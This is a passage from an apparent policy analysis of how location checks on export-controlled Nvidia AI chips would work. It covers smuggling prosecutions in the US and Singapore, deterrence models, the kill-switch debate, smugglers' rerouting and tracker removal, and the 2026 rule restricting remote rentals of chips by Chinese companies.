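A signed, timed reply proves that a device holding the chip's key was within a certain distance of a server at a certain moment. A defense lawyer could ask whether somebody had copied the key or tampered with the server's clock, so BIS would need an engineer to testify. The reply also doesn't show who sent the chip to China, even if the court accepts it as evidence.

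To convict the Malaysian buyer under the Export Control Reform Act, prosecutors must prove that the buyer willfully sent a controlled chip to China without a license, which roughly means that the buyer knew this was illegal. The reply helps to prove that the chip moved, and BIS can check its own files for a license, but neither shows what the buyer knew. The buyer might say that it resold the server in good faith to another Malaysian company, or that a thief took the server.

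Prosecutors usually prove knowledge from what people wrote, said and hid. In the Houston case, the US Department of Justice alleges that Benlin Yuan agreed to tell inspectors not to say the goods were going to China. He also allegedly discussed a cover story to get detained goods released, and false information to give US authorities about the customer. Prosecutors can also charge a conspiracy without showing that any chip arrived, as they did over the Thailand order.

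An alert can still help prove knowledge later. If BIS tells a forwarder that chips from its last shipment are in China, and the forwarder then handles another shipment for the same buyer, the forwarder can no longer claim it suspected nothing. A buyer who responds to an inquiry with forged inventory records commits a second offense, which may be easier to prove than the first.

BIS has a lighter burden when it seeks a civil fine. It generally has to prove only that a company made the unlicensed export, not that the company knew it was breaking the rules.

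### How quickly can the government act?

The quickest response is to stop goods that haven't left yet. Officers can detain a shipment that is still in the United States. If the servers are in a foreign factory, BIS can send the seller a letter requiring a license for its next sale. It used such a letter in August 2022 to stop Nvidia's sales of A100s and H100s to China, several weeks before it published the general rule.

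Penalties take longer. The table starts each count from the offense where its date is known, and otherwise from the first official step.

| Response | Starting point | Action | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention of goods | Tip about a New Jersey warehouse, May 10, 2025 | BIS detained the chips, May 13, 2025 | 3 days |
| End of sales | BIS asked Nvidia for Megaspeed records, May 2025 | Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, June 2025 | About 1 month |
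| Guilty plea | Hsu's exports began, October 2024 | Hsu pleaded guilty, October 2025 | About 12 months |
| Arrest | ALX's alleged exports began, October 2022 or later | Agents arrested both owners, August 2025 | Up to 34 months |
| Civil fine | Seagate's last illegal sale to Huawei, September 2021 | BIS fined Seagate, April 2023 | 19 months |
| Entity List | BIS opened its Megaspeed inquiry, 2024 | BIS listed Megaspeed, November 2026 | 23 to 34 months |

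If a chip has a useful life of four years, a buyer who runs it for two years before anyone acts has already gotten half of its value.

Between the start of the second Trump administration and mid-November 2026, the Justice Department charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. **Arrest** is straightforward when suspects live in the United States, as most in the smaller cases did. Suspects abroad have to be in a country that will extradite them. The United States has extradition treaties with Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but none with China, and it suspended its agreement with Hong Kong in 2020. Extradition also usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, which is a problem where breaking US export rules is not a local offense.

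**Forfeiture** lets the government keep smuggled goods and the proceeds of a crime, but only if it can seize them. In the Houston investigation, it seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, but it could not recover the chips already in China. Hao Global could also be fined up to twice its gross gain, though a shell company may have little money left to pay the fine.

BIS can also cut a company or person off from future supplies with a **denial order**, which bars them from taking part in exports of US-controlled goods and bars others from supplying them with those goods. BIS can issue a temporary order without a hearing, for up to 180 days at a time, to prevent an imminent violation. In April 2022, it issued one against the Russian airline Aeroflot, about six weeks after new controls on aircraft took effect. Aeroflot kept flying, helped by parts that came through third countries.

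The **Entity List** requires a license for exports to the companies on it. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), from the technology blog Bot Mutiny, quotes the November rule that listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. BIS will refuse licenses for exports to them by default. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't state that any took place. One of the seven is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, which denies that it ever diverted controlled chips.

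BIS could therefore list the Malaysian buyer in the example based on a confirmed reply and some suspicious papers, long before prosecutors had enough evidence for a trial. But a listing doesn't affect the servers the company already has.

The chipmaker can refuse **updates, repairs and warranty service** to the owner in China, but this would probably do only modest harm. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year mentioned earlier, an owner who could never replace a chip would still have 98 percent of them working after four years. Chips under heavier use may fail faster, but independent shops in Shenzhen already repair banned Nvidia chips. Losing software updates could matter more for the newest systems, if the owner can't get the updates another way.

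### Singapore's fraud case

Transit countries can reach people and money that the United States can't. Singapore has gone furthest. It does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it charged suspects with fraud under its own law for lying to their suppliers.

The investigation began with an anonymous tip. According to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, three executives of the Aperia Group, a Singaporean technology company, told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. Another defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Supermicro that a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep its servers and lease them out. Police believe that servers in the case went to Malaysia, possibly with Nvidia chips inside.

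Singapore charged two of the executives and Li in February 2025, about 15 months after the first alleged false statement, and the third executive in April 2026. These four had not entered pleas by July 1, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, appeared in court on November 13, 2026. Two companies linked to Shi allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. If each server had eight chips, they held about 7,300 chips in total. Five people and six companies now face charges.

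The police have also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, allegedly used more than S$38 million in criminal proceeds to buy a house (Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*).

To prove the fraud charges, prosecutors need to show only that the statements to suppliers were dishonest, not that a server reached China. That makes the charges a useful alternative when investigators lose track of the servers, as they did in Malaysia. In March 2025, Singapore asked Malaysia and the United States to help it find the servers' final destination, according to Bangkok Post's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*. Malaysia's trade ministry opened its own inquiry that month (The Star's *Miti investigating allegation Nvidia's AI chips moved to Malaysia from Singapore* (2025)).

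The Megaspeed part of the investigation has gone less well. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), police were trying to find out whether servers had been sent on from Malaysia, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. They needed records from Supermicro, which gave them "limited cooperation", and repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI produced little. Prior (2026) reports in Foreign Policy Journal that Supermicro has said it cooperated.

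Singapore and the United States were also slow to share information. Singapore's inquiry began in February 2025, but its government did not learn that the United States was interested in Megaspeed until June 24, when BIS agents visited the company. Police impounded Alice Huang's passport that day and kept it for eight months. In February 2026, they concluded that they had insufficient evidence of an offense by her over the declarations. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information, let her leave and barred her from returning. Six other people under investigation have stayed out of Singapore since the inquiry began.

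A location check could have helped the police where they were stuck. A signed reply from a server in China would have shown that it had left Malaysia, and the police would not have needed help from Supermicro or the FBI to establish this. The reply would not have shown that Huang knew a declaration was false, so the case against her might have ended the same way.

It is also unclear whether an earlier alert would have sped up the American investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, cites a New York Times report that Commerce stopped its inquiry after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. Commerce and the Justice Department describe the change as a handover to Justice, which took the lead after the June visit. No criminal charges against Megaspeed itself had become public by late November 2026.

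### Can anyone get the chips back?

US agents have no power to search a data center in mainland China or remove its servers, and they need the Chinese government's agreement even to do an end-use check there. The buyer probably hasn't broken Chinese law. A 2018 Chinese law also bars people and companies in China from helping foreign criminal investigations without official permission, so a data-center owner who hands over records could be punished.

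The realistic chance of recovering smuggled chips is in the transit country. Suppose the Malaysian buyer sends ten of its 50 servers to China each month, and a chip from the first batch replies three months after the shipments begin. If 30 servers have gone by then, the other 20 may still be in a warehouse near Kuala Lumpur. They can't reply from their crates, but the shipping papers may show where they are. Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips since July 2025, which gives its officers grounds under Malaysian law to stop the crates.

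This depends on the foreign government acting within days. The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026) reports that Singapore is working with the United States on a mechanism to help enforce the chip controls. If location alerts went through such a mechanism, local police could act on them without having to learn of an American investigation by chance.

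### Should chipmakers be able to disable a smuggled chip?

A remote off switch would avoid the problem of recovering smuggled chips, because it could disable a chip in Shenzhen without anyone's help. Representative Bill Foster proposed something similar in May 2025, when he called for rules that would keep unlicensed chips from starting up.

With the simpler kind of off switch, the chipmaker sends the chip a signed command to shut down. The chip has to be online to receive it, so the command wouldn't reach the offline clusters that location checks also miss. Under the middle assumptions used earlier, it could reach at most about 40,000 of the 280,000 chips smuggled in a year. Buyers would also have a much stronger reason to keep their clusters offline, and investigators would then lose location data that might have led them to the seller.

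In the other design, each chip needs a new digital permit every few months and stops working without one. This would disable even clusters that never connect, if their owners couldn't forge a permit or remove the check. But it would also stop an honest owner's offline cluster unless someone carried in new permits by hand. Every chip in the world would depend on the permits arriving.

The security objection applies to both designs. Anyone who stole the signing key, or broke into the system that issues the permits, might be able to shut down hospitals' and governments' computers along with smugglers'. A false alert would also do far more damage by switching off a working data center than by prompting a phone call. With 2 million tracked chips and a false-alert rate of 0.1 percent, automatic disabling would shut down about 2,000 legitimate chips.

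Foreign customers might also doubt that the United States would use the switch only against smugglers. A government in a trade dispute with Washington would have to consider that its data centers could be shut down. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any, and its stated position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

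The bill's supporters now mostly agree with Nvidia on this. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location-checking software could not slow or disable a chip, even after someone moved it. Congress was at first more open to slowing or disabling smuggled chips. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* of May 2025, would have required a study of ways "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If the Commerce Department had judged such a mechanism appropriate, the department would have had two years to require it for exports.

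The Action Fund quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing stops a chip from working outside a set area). The June 2026 text has a similar clause. The Action Fund says that the bill now "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but neither clause, on its face, would stop a chipmaker from installing one voluntarily, or stop the Department from asking for one under its other powers, for example as a condition of an export license.

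## Would tracking deter smugglers more than it catches them?

Because officials can rarely recover a chip from China, most of the benefit of tracking has to come from preventing future shipments. Investigators who detect a past shipment learn only who sent it, which can stop the next one if suppliers refuse the smugglers' orders or police arrest them. Tracking could also deter people from smuggling at all, if they expect to lose more than they gain.

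IAPS expects location checks both to deter smugglers and to catch them. Feldgoise, however, told Tavenner that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is "unknowable". A simple model can at least show how high the risk would have to be to deter smugglers.

### How much risk can a smuggler afford?

Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $400,000 each and sells them in China for $600,000, a 50 percent markup. If officers seize one server in three, the smuggler earns $200,000 on each of the two that get through, loses $400,000 on the third, and breaks even.

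More generally, let m be the markup, p the chance of being caught, and f the fine as a multiple of what the goods cost. A smuggler who is caught loses the goods and pays the fine. The average profit, as a share of the goods' cost, is

(1 − p)m − p(1 + f)

This is zero when

p = m / (1 + m + f)

With a 50 percent markup, smuggling breaks even when the chance of being caught is 33 percent without a fine, or 20 percent with a fine equal to the cost of the goods. If the fine is twice the cost, roughly the maximum civil penalty, the break-even chance falls to 14 percent. The model leaves out prison, which would deter many people even if the chance of being caught were much lower.

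In July 2025, eight-chip B200 servers sold in China for about 50 percent more than the standard price, according to DIGITIMES. Finviz's *Nvidia Chips Fetch Record Premiums On China's Black Market* gives the same premium for H200 servers in January 2026. The price of an eight-chip server with the newer B300 then rose from 4 million yuan to more than 8 million in six months, according to a Financial Times report cited in OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. The report put the usual US price at about $400,000.

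| Eight-chip server | Price in China | Markup | Break-even risk, no fine | Fine equal to cost | Fine twice the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300, around the end of 2025 | $550,000 | 38% | 27% | 16% | 11% |
| B200, July 2025 | $420,000–$490,000 | 50% | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| H200, January 2026 | $330,000 | 50% | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| B300, mid-2026 | $1.1 million | 175% | **64%** | **47%** | **37%** |

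The markup may have risen further since. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) puts the black-market price of a B300 "rack" at $2.8 million in November. If "rack" means an eight-chip server and the US price hasn't changed, the markup is 600 percent, and a smuggler who faced no fine could lose six out of seven servers and still break even. But some racks hold many more than eight chips, so the comparison may be wrong.

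Current methods detect perhaps 25 percent of smuggled chips, and ping-based checks would raise this to about 36 percent under the middle estimate. At a 50 percent markup, that increase would turn a profit into a loss for a smuggler who faced no fine. At a 175 percent markup, smuggling would become less profitable but still be well worth the risk. The smuggler's current chance of losing the goods is lower than 25 percent, because that figure includes chips that were detected eventually, often after the smuggler had sold them.

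### Does a high price mean that enforcement is working?

If smugglers compete with one another, the markup should settle near the level that just covers their risk. Solving the formula for that markup gives p(1 + f)/(1 − p). Without a fine, the markup is 33 percent at a 25 percent risk and 56 percent at a 36 percent risk. If tracking raised the risk from 25 to 36 percent, it would work like a tax, raising the price in China of a $400,000 server from about $533,000 to $625,000.

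How many sales this prevented would depend on how buyers responded to the higher price. If the 17 percent increase made them buy 15 percent fewer chips, smugglers would bring in about 42,000 fewer a year than the 280,000 Epoch AI estimates. Pings would reveal 40,000 under the middle assumptions, so on these figures tracking would prevent the smuggling of roughly as many chips as it caught. But companies that already pay $1.1 million for a $400,000 server may hardly cut their purchases over another 17 percent.

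An earlier Financial Times report suggests that the risk was once small. According to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, access to Nvidia's banned chips cost less in Chinese data centers than in American ones. Semafor attributes the later price increases to a smuggling crackdown and a rush to buy.

But other things changed at the same time. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that a Chinese customs freeze held up chips the United States had approved. By July, Nvidia had also more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips, according to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026). Mandatory location checks didn't exist yet, so they can't explain any of these price increases. The increases do suggest that ordinary enforcement and stricter sellers can make smuggled chips much more expensive.

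Higher prices also increase profits for the smugglers who remain. When the B300 markup rose from 38 to 175 percent, the detection risk at which smuggling breaks even, assuming no fine, more than doubled. A detection rate just high enough to stop the trade at the end of 2025 would therefore not have stopped it six months later.

### What does an alert cost a seller who has been paid?

The break-even formula assumes that a smuggler who is caught loses the goods. That is true of a seizure at an airport, but by the time a chip in China responds to a location check, the seller has probably been paid.

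The seller then keeps the markup and risks only the fine, so the average profit is m − pf and the seller breaks even when the chance of being caught is m/f. With a 50 percent markup and a fine equal to the cost of the goods, that chance is 50 percent, compared with 20 percent when the goods are also at risk. If nobody can collect a fine, the sale is profitable at any detection rate.

Many sellers are in that position. DIGITIMES reports that a distributor called Gate of the Era sold several hundred B200 servers for nearly $400 million. At a 50 percent markup, about $133 million would have been gross profit. An alert from one of those servers would do the distributor little direct harm, since selling them isn't a crime in China. But it could hurt the distributor's suppliers abroad, who might be hard to replace.

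Deterrence should therefore work best on people who live in the United States or in a country that will arrest them. Someone like Hsu, who ran Hao Global from a Houston suburb, has much more reason to worry about an alert months after the sale than someone running a shell company from Shenzhen.

Tracking could still make chips worth less to buyers, which would cut the profits of sellers whom nobody can arrest. A buyer who has to keep a cluster offline can train models on it, but can't easily use it to serve customers over the internet. If buyers paid 10 percent less for such chips, the price in the first example would fall from $600,000 to $540,000 and the markup from 50 to 35 percent. The smuggler would earn $60,000 less on every sale, even if officials never detected a chip. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that a method can be valuable even if smugglers can evade it, as long as evading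 it costs more.

BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025) cites a Financial Times finding that smugglers took at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China in three months. According to the same article, Nvidia told Reuters that building data centers with smuggled chips is inefficient, but any inefficiency evidently did not deter these buyers.

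### How many shipments does a ring make before detection?

Most of the prosecuted smugglers planned more than one shipment. Suppose each shipment by a smuggling ring has the same chance q of detection, and the first detection ends the ring. The chance that detection comes on shipment n is (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹q, because the first n − 1 shipments must go undetected. The ring makes 1/q shipments on average, including the detected one.

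If each shipment has a 10 percent chance of being detected, a smuggling ring would be caught on its tenth shipment, on average. At 20 percent, it would be caught on its fifth. Even a weak check can therefore limit how much a ring sends, although the number of shipments would vary widely by chance. At 10 percent, about one ring in eight would get through 20 shipments undetected (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

ALX made at least 21 shipments, which would fit a detection chance of about 5 percent per shipment, but one case is weak evidence for any rate.

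In reality, a ring keeps shipping while officials work on the alert. If it sends one shipment a month and officials need six months to stop it, six more get through:

| Chance of detection per shipment | Average shipments if the ring stops at once | If officials take six months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 26 |
| 10% | 10 | 16 |
| 20% | 5 | 11 |
| 33% | 3 | 9 |

At a 10 percent chance of detection, reducing the delay from six months to one would lower the average from 16 shipments to 11. Doubling the chance of detection instead would have the same effect. BIS may find it easier to respond to alerts faster than to get replies from twice as many smuggled clusters.

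Stopping a ring does not necessarily deter the next one. With a 10 percent chance of seizure and one $400,000 server per shipment, a ring makes nine successful sales on average before losing a server. At a 50 percent markup, it earns $1.8 million on those sales and loses $400,000 on the seized server, for a profit of $1.4 million. Its members would have good reason to start again under another name. If they needed three months to set up a new company after each seizure and then shipped monthly for ten months, they would be shipping about 77 percent of the time. Arresting them would prevent far more smuggling than closing the company.

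### Is it better to raise the risk or the penalty?

Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the research on punishment in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters crime much more effectively than the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters much more crime.

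The break-even formula supports the same conclusion. If a smuggler earns a 50 percent markup and faces a 10 percent chance of seizure, with a fine equal to the cost of the goods, doubling the chance of seizure to 20 percent would eliminate the average profit. Raising the fine alone would have the same effect only if the fine reached 3.5 times the cost of the goods, which is well above the usual civil maximum, and the government would still have to collect it.

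Most of the research Nagin reviewed is about ordinary crime and policing. Chip smugglers might weigh penalties more carefully than burglars do, since they run businesses and plan months ahead. A risk can deter them only if they know about it.

Research on stolen cars offers a closer comparison. In a 1998 paper, the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Thefts fell sharply in American cities with Lojack, even though only a small share of cars had it. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had a transmitter, so stealing any car became riskier.

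Lojack had a different effect in Mexico, where Ford installed it in particular new models sold in some states. Marco Gonzalez-Navarro found in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013) that thefts of the equipped cars fell by 48 percent. But thieves knew which cars to avoid, and they stole more of the same models in states without Lojack.

Mandatory checks on new AI chips would probably work more like the Mexican scheme, because everyone would know which models had them. A chip's new owner can also stop the tracking by keeping the chip offline, whereas a car thief has to find the transmitter first. BIS could recover some of the American advantage by announcing that it inspects chips but choosing the chips, sites and dates unpredictably.

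### How did smugglers respond to hidden trackers?

In an August 2025 Reuters report carried by BusinessDay, people in the server trade described trackers that US authorities had hidden in the packaging of Dell and Supermicro servers. They said one 2024 shipment had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. Agents have used similar devices for decades. In 1985, customs officers at a Houston airport put one in a crate of export-controlled equipment from Hughes Aircraft.

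Investigators sometimes install a tracker with only administrative approval, but a warrant makes it easier to use the data as evidence. Reuters couldn't establish how often agents had used trackers on chip shipments.

Smugglers soon learned to look for trackers. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly inspected diverted servers for them, and another person said they had seen videos of resellers removing them. A court affidavit in the ALX case quotes a message to Shiwei Yang about trackers on H200 servers: "you must look for it carefully".

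These resellers kept selling but changed their methods. Searching a server takes some time, but it costs little compared with a profit of $200,000. Reuters interviewed resellers who were still in business, so its report can't show how many others gave up.

The resellers' habits of searching boxes and removing trackers suggest how smugglers would respond to location checks. Smugglers can't remove a signing key from a chip the way they can remove a tracker. But if buyers can keep a cluster offline as easily as resellers can search a box, the checks will mostly change where buyers connect their chips.

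### Where would the smuggling go?

Smugglers who find one route too risky may use another. TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that smugglers under US pressure on Southeast Asian routes began buying chips in Britain, France, Germany and Denmark in late 2025 and sending them through Hong Kong. The old routes could carry large servers for training AI models, while the European ones mostly carry single chips that buyers have to assemble into working systems in China. People in the trade called the new routes smaller and less reliable.

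Buyers have also switched to other chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of a server with A100s, a five-year-old model, roughly tripled to as much as $82,000. It also reports that companies modified gaming cards to run AI models. According to TechSpot, the price of the RTX 5090 gaming card rose from 20,000 to 50,000 yuan in five months. If location checks cover only the newest data-center chips, older models and gaming cards would become even more attractive to smugglers.

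Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and restricting those rentals may make more chips available to smugglers. After BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Those chips could go to lawful buyers or to smugglers.

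Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented". The European route supports this, but it also shows that a detour can substantially reduce the computing power smugglers deliver. For example, if tracking kept 100 B300s from reaching China through Malaysia, smugglers might replace 40 of them through Europe, and buyers might take 60 smuggled A100s instead of the rest. The number of smuggled chips would be the same, but a B300 has roughly seven times the computing power of an A100, so the buyers would get about half the power they wanted.

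### How could anyone measure deterrence?

If location alerts fell by half after a year, BIS might conclude that smuggling had fallen by half. It would see the same decline if twice as many smugglers had learned to keep their chips silent. Other evidence would help to distinguish the two:

| Evidence | If smugglers give up | If they only hide better |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts from chips in China | Fall | Fall |
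| Missing chips in random possession checks | Fall | Stay about the same |
| Newly smuggled chips in Chinese contracts, listings and network scans | Fall | Stay about the same |
| Price in China of tracked chips, compared with similar untracked ones | Rises, because they are scarcer | Falls, because buyers have to keep them offline |

Outsiders already find some chips without location checks. Liu reports in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the security firm Lava found 32 B300s linked to China Telecom's network. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes Blackwell equipment, including a rack designed for 72 chips, at a data center linked to Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Regular searches using the same method could show a trend. But network scans miss offline clusters, and journalists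 find only what their sources show them, so neither can measure smuggling on its own.

CSET is right that nobody can calculate the amount of deterrence in advance, but "unknowable" may be too strong once a scheme is running, because the Lojack studies measured deterrence. Those researchers could count on car owners to report thefts to the police, whereas nobody involved in a chip diversion has a reason to report it. Random possession checks are the best available substitute for those reports.

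BIS could also introduce tracking in stages. It could register chips in a dozen countries, start location checks in half of them chosen by lot, and inspect random samples of chips from both groups a year later. If 3 percent of chips were missing without location checks and 1.5 percent with them, samples of 1,000 from each group would be just large enough to show that the difference was probably not due to chance. BIS would then have to find out whether smugglers had moved to the countries without location checks, much as thefts of Ford cars fell in one Mexican state and rose in another. If smugglers had moved, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of tracking.

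## Why can tracking not detect remote use of chips from China?

A Chinese company can rent controlled chips in a data center abroad and use them over the internet without smuggling any. The chips stay at their registered locations, so location checks are accurate and produce no alerts. Until November 2026, lawyers generally considered this legal, so companies had little reason to hide it, and reporters could describe some of the contracts in detail.

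### Two rentals in Southeast Asia

In 2025, INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, rented Nvidia chips in Jakarta. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes *The Wall Street Journal*'s investigation of the deal. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California, which sold 32 server racks containing 2,304 Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Aivres also found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat, which bought the racks only after INF Tech had signed a contract. Representatives of Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder heads an AI institute, reportedly joined the negotiations, but the university didn't sign anything. The racks were in Jakarta by October 2025.

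ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, planned a much larger project in Malaysia. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, which also draws on the *Journal*, describes about 36,000 B200s that would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance would rent them from Aolani Cloud, which investors set up in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. Aolani said its customers did not own the chips or have any claim over them.

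Aivres would supply the hardware for this deal too, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Aolani had only about $100 million worth of equipment at the time, and the new cluster would have been worth 25 times as much. It wasn't clear who was paying for the cluster, though Aolani had reportedly started making payments. Neither article shows that the cluster ever went into operation.

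Both deals seem to have been legal when the companies made them. Exports to Malaysia and Indonesia usually needed no license, and the chips belonged to companies without a Chinese parent. Neither INF Tech nor ByteDance was on the Entity List. An Nvidia spokesman said the rules were designed to "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries".

Buying the chips, unlike renting them, would have required a license. BIS reminded exporters in May, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the license requirement for companies with a Chinese parent dates from November 2023. Before the new rule, ByteDance could therefore have had two identical clusters in the same building in Malaysia, one rented lawfully from Aolani and one bought by its own subsidiary without a license, and both would have passed every location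 check.

A third case shows how hard these arrangements can be to tell apart. According to a *New York Times* report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor. To decide whether those chips had needed a license, an official would have to find out who owned Speedmatrix and who had bought the chips.

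### What would a location check show?

If a trusted server in Jakarta pinged the chips that Indosat bought, they would reply within a few milliseconds. A registry would correctly list Indosat as the owner and Jakarta as the site.

INF Tech's engineers in Shanghai are about 4,400 kilometers from the chips, so their commands take at least 22 milliseconds to arrive. The ping travels only between the trusted server and the chip, so it doesn't measure that delay. As with hidden ownership, the chance of a mismatch is zero, so covering more chips or building more servers wouldn't help detect remote use.

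Monitoring the data center's internet traffic would not reliably detect remote use from China either. The traffic is normally encrypted, and a customer can connect through an office in a third country. ByteDance, for example, has large AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. Some customers have hardly needed a network because they carried their data to the country where the servers were. In 2025, the *Journal* described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held the data for training a model on rented servers there.

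Location checks can at least rule out that chips were moved to China. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips to China, and *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the company is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access. If Megaspeed's missing chips all sent fast replies to a server in Malaysia, investigators could stop suspecting that those chips were in China and concentrate on whether Chinese companies were using them remotely.

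### Which data centers need a license?

The interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts remote access by controlling the supply of chips. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers controlled chips now needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. This requirement applies in every foreign country. The rule also has a separate license requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries.

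"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that BIS also uses to decide which chips to control. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. The limit is therefore around 760 H100s or 330 B200s, and the reported rentals would be far above it:

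| Rental | Blackwell chips | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Jakarta | 2,304 | 83 million | 7 |
| ByteDance in Indonesia (under consideration) | 7,000 | 250 million | 21 |
| ByteDance in Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 1.3 billion | 108 |

The limit applies to capacity at one time, not to total use, so a customer can stay below it and still do a lot of computing over several months. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, to train its V3 model in 2024. A B200 is a little more than twice as fast, so 330 of them could repeat that training in about five months. V3 is far behind the best models of late 2026, but it was a capable model.

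An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several of its own buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources and balance work as a single system. But renting from unrelated providers may get around the limit. If a Chinese company rented 300 B200s from each of four separate cloud companies, it would have 1,200 chips, and each provider would be below the limit as long as it had no other sizeable Chinese customers.

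The rule covers customers headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. It would cover INF Tech, which is in Shanghai, even though its founder is an American citizen. It would also cover ByteDance's Singapore office because of where its parent has its headquarters. It might not cover a company that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and had no Chinese parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers and exporters to look for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, so they should notice such a customer. However, having a minority shareholder in China does not appear to trigger the license requirement.

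The rule also applies when a data center changes its customers. If Aolani had bought chips to serve a Malaysian bank and later rented them to ByteDance, it would then need a license. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

The Bureau makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for TikTok's users, because it doesn't consider them the same kind of threat. ByteDance wanted the Malaysian cluster for AI research and for its customers' growing use of AI, so the exception probably wouldn't cover most of that work. But the same chips could run a recommender system during the day and train a language model at night. To check that a customer kept to the exception, somebody would need to know which programs it ran.

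The rule also covers only data centers overseas. If ByteDance rented the same chips in Ohio, nobody would have exported them, so the license requirement apparently wouldn't apply.

When the rule took effect, existing rentals above the limit immediately required a license, but the chips' responses to a location check would have been the same on November 20 as on November 18.

### Does BIS have the authority to restrict rentals?

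The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over the movement of goods, software and technology, and renting out a computer moves none of them across a border. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity is not an export. Avellar and Grunewald write that as of July 2026 the export regulations still didn't directly cover cloud access, although BIS could attach conditions to a chip license or use its controls on the activities of Americans.

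The Remote Access Security Act, introduced in both the House and the Senate, would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access when national security or foreign policy is at stake. It was still before Congress in July. If it passed, BIS could restrict remote access even when no chip had been exported, as with the data center in Ohio.

BIS issued its rule without waiting for the bill. The regulations already define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use or end user, and BIS can argue that a new Chinese tenant is such a change. A data center could answer that it still owns and operates the same machine in the same building, and that Congress would have little reason to debate a new power if BIS already had it. The second argument isn't very strong, because Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about an existing power.

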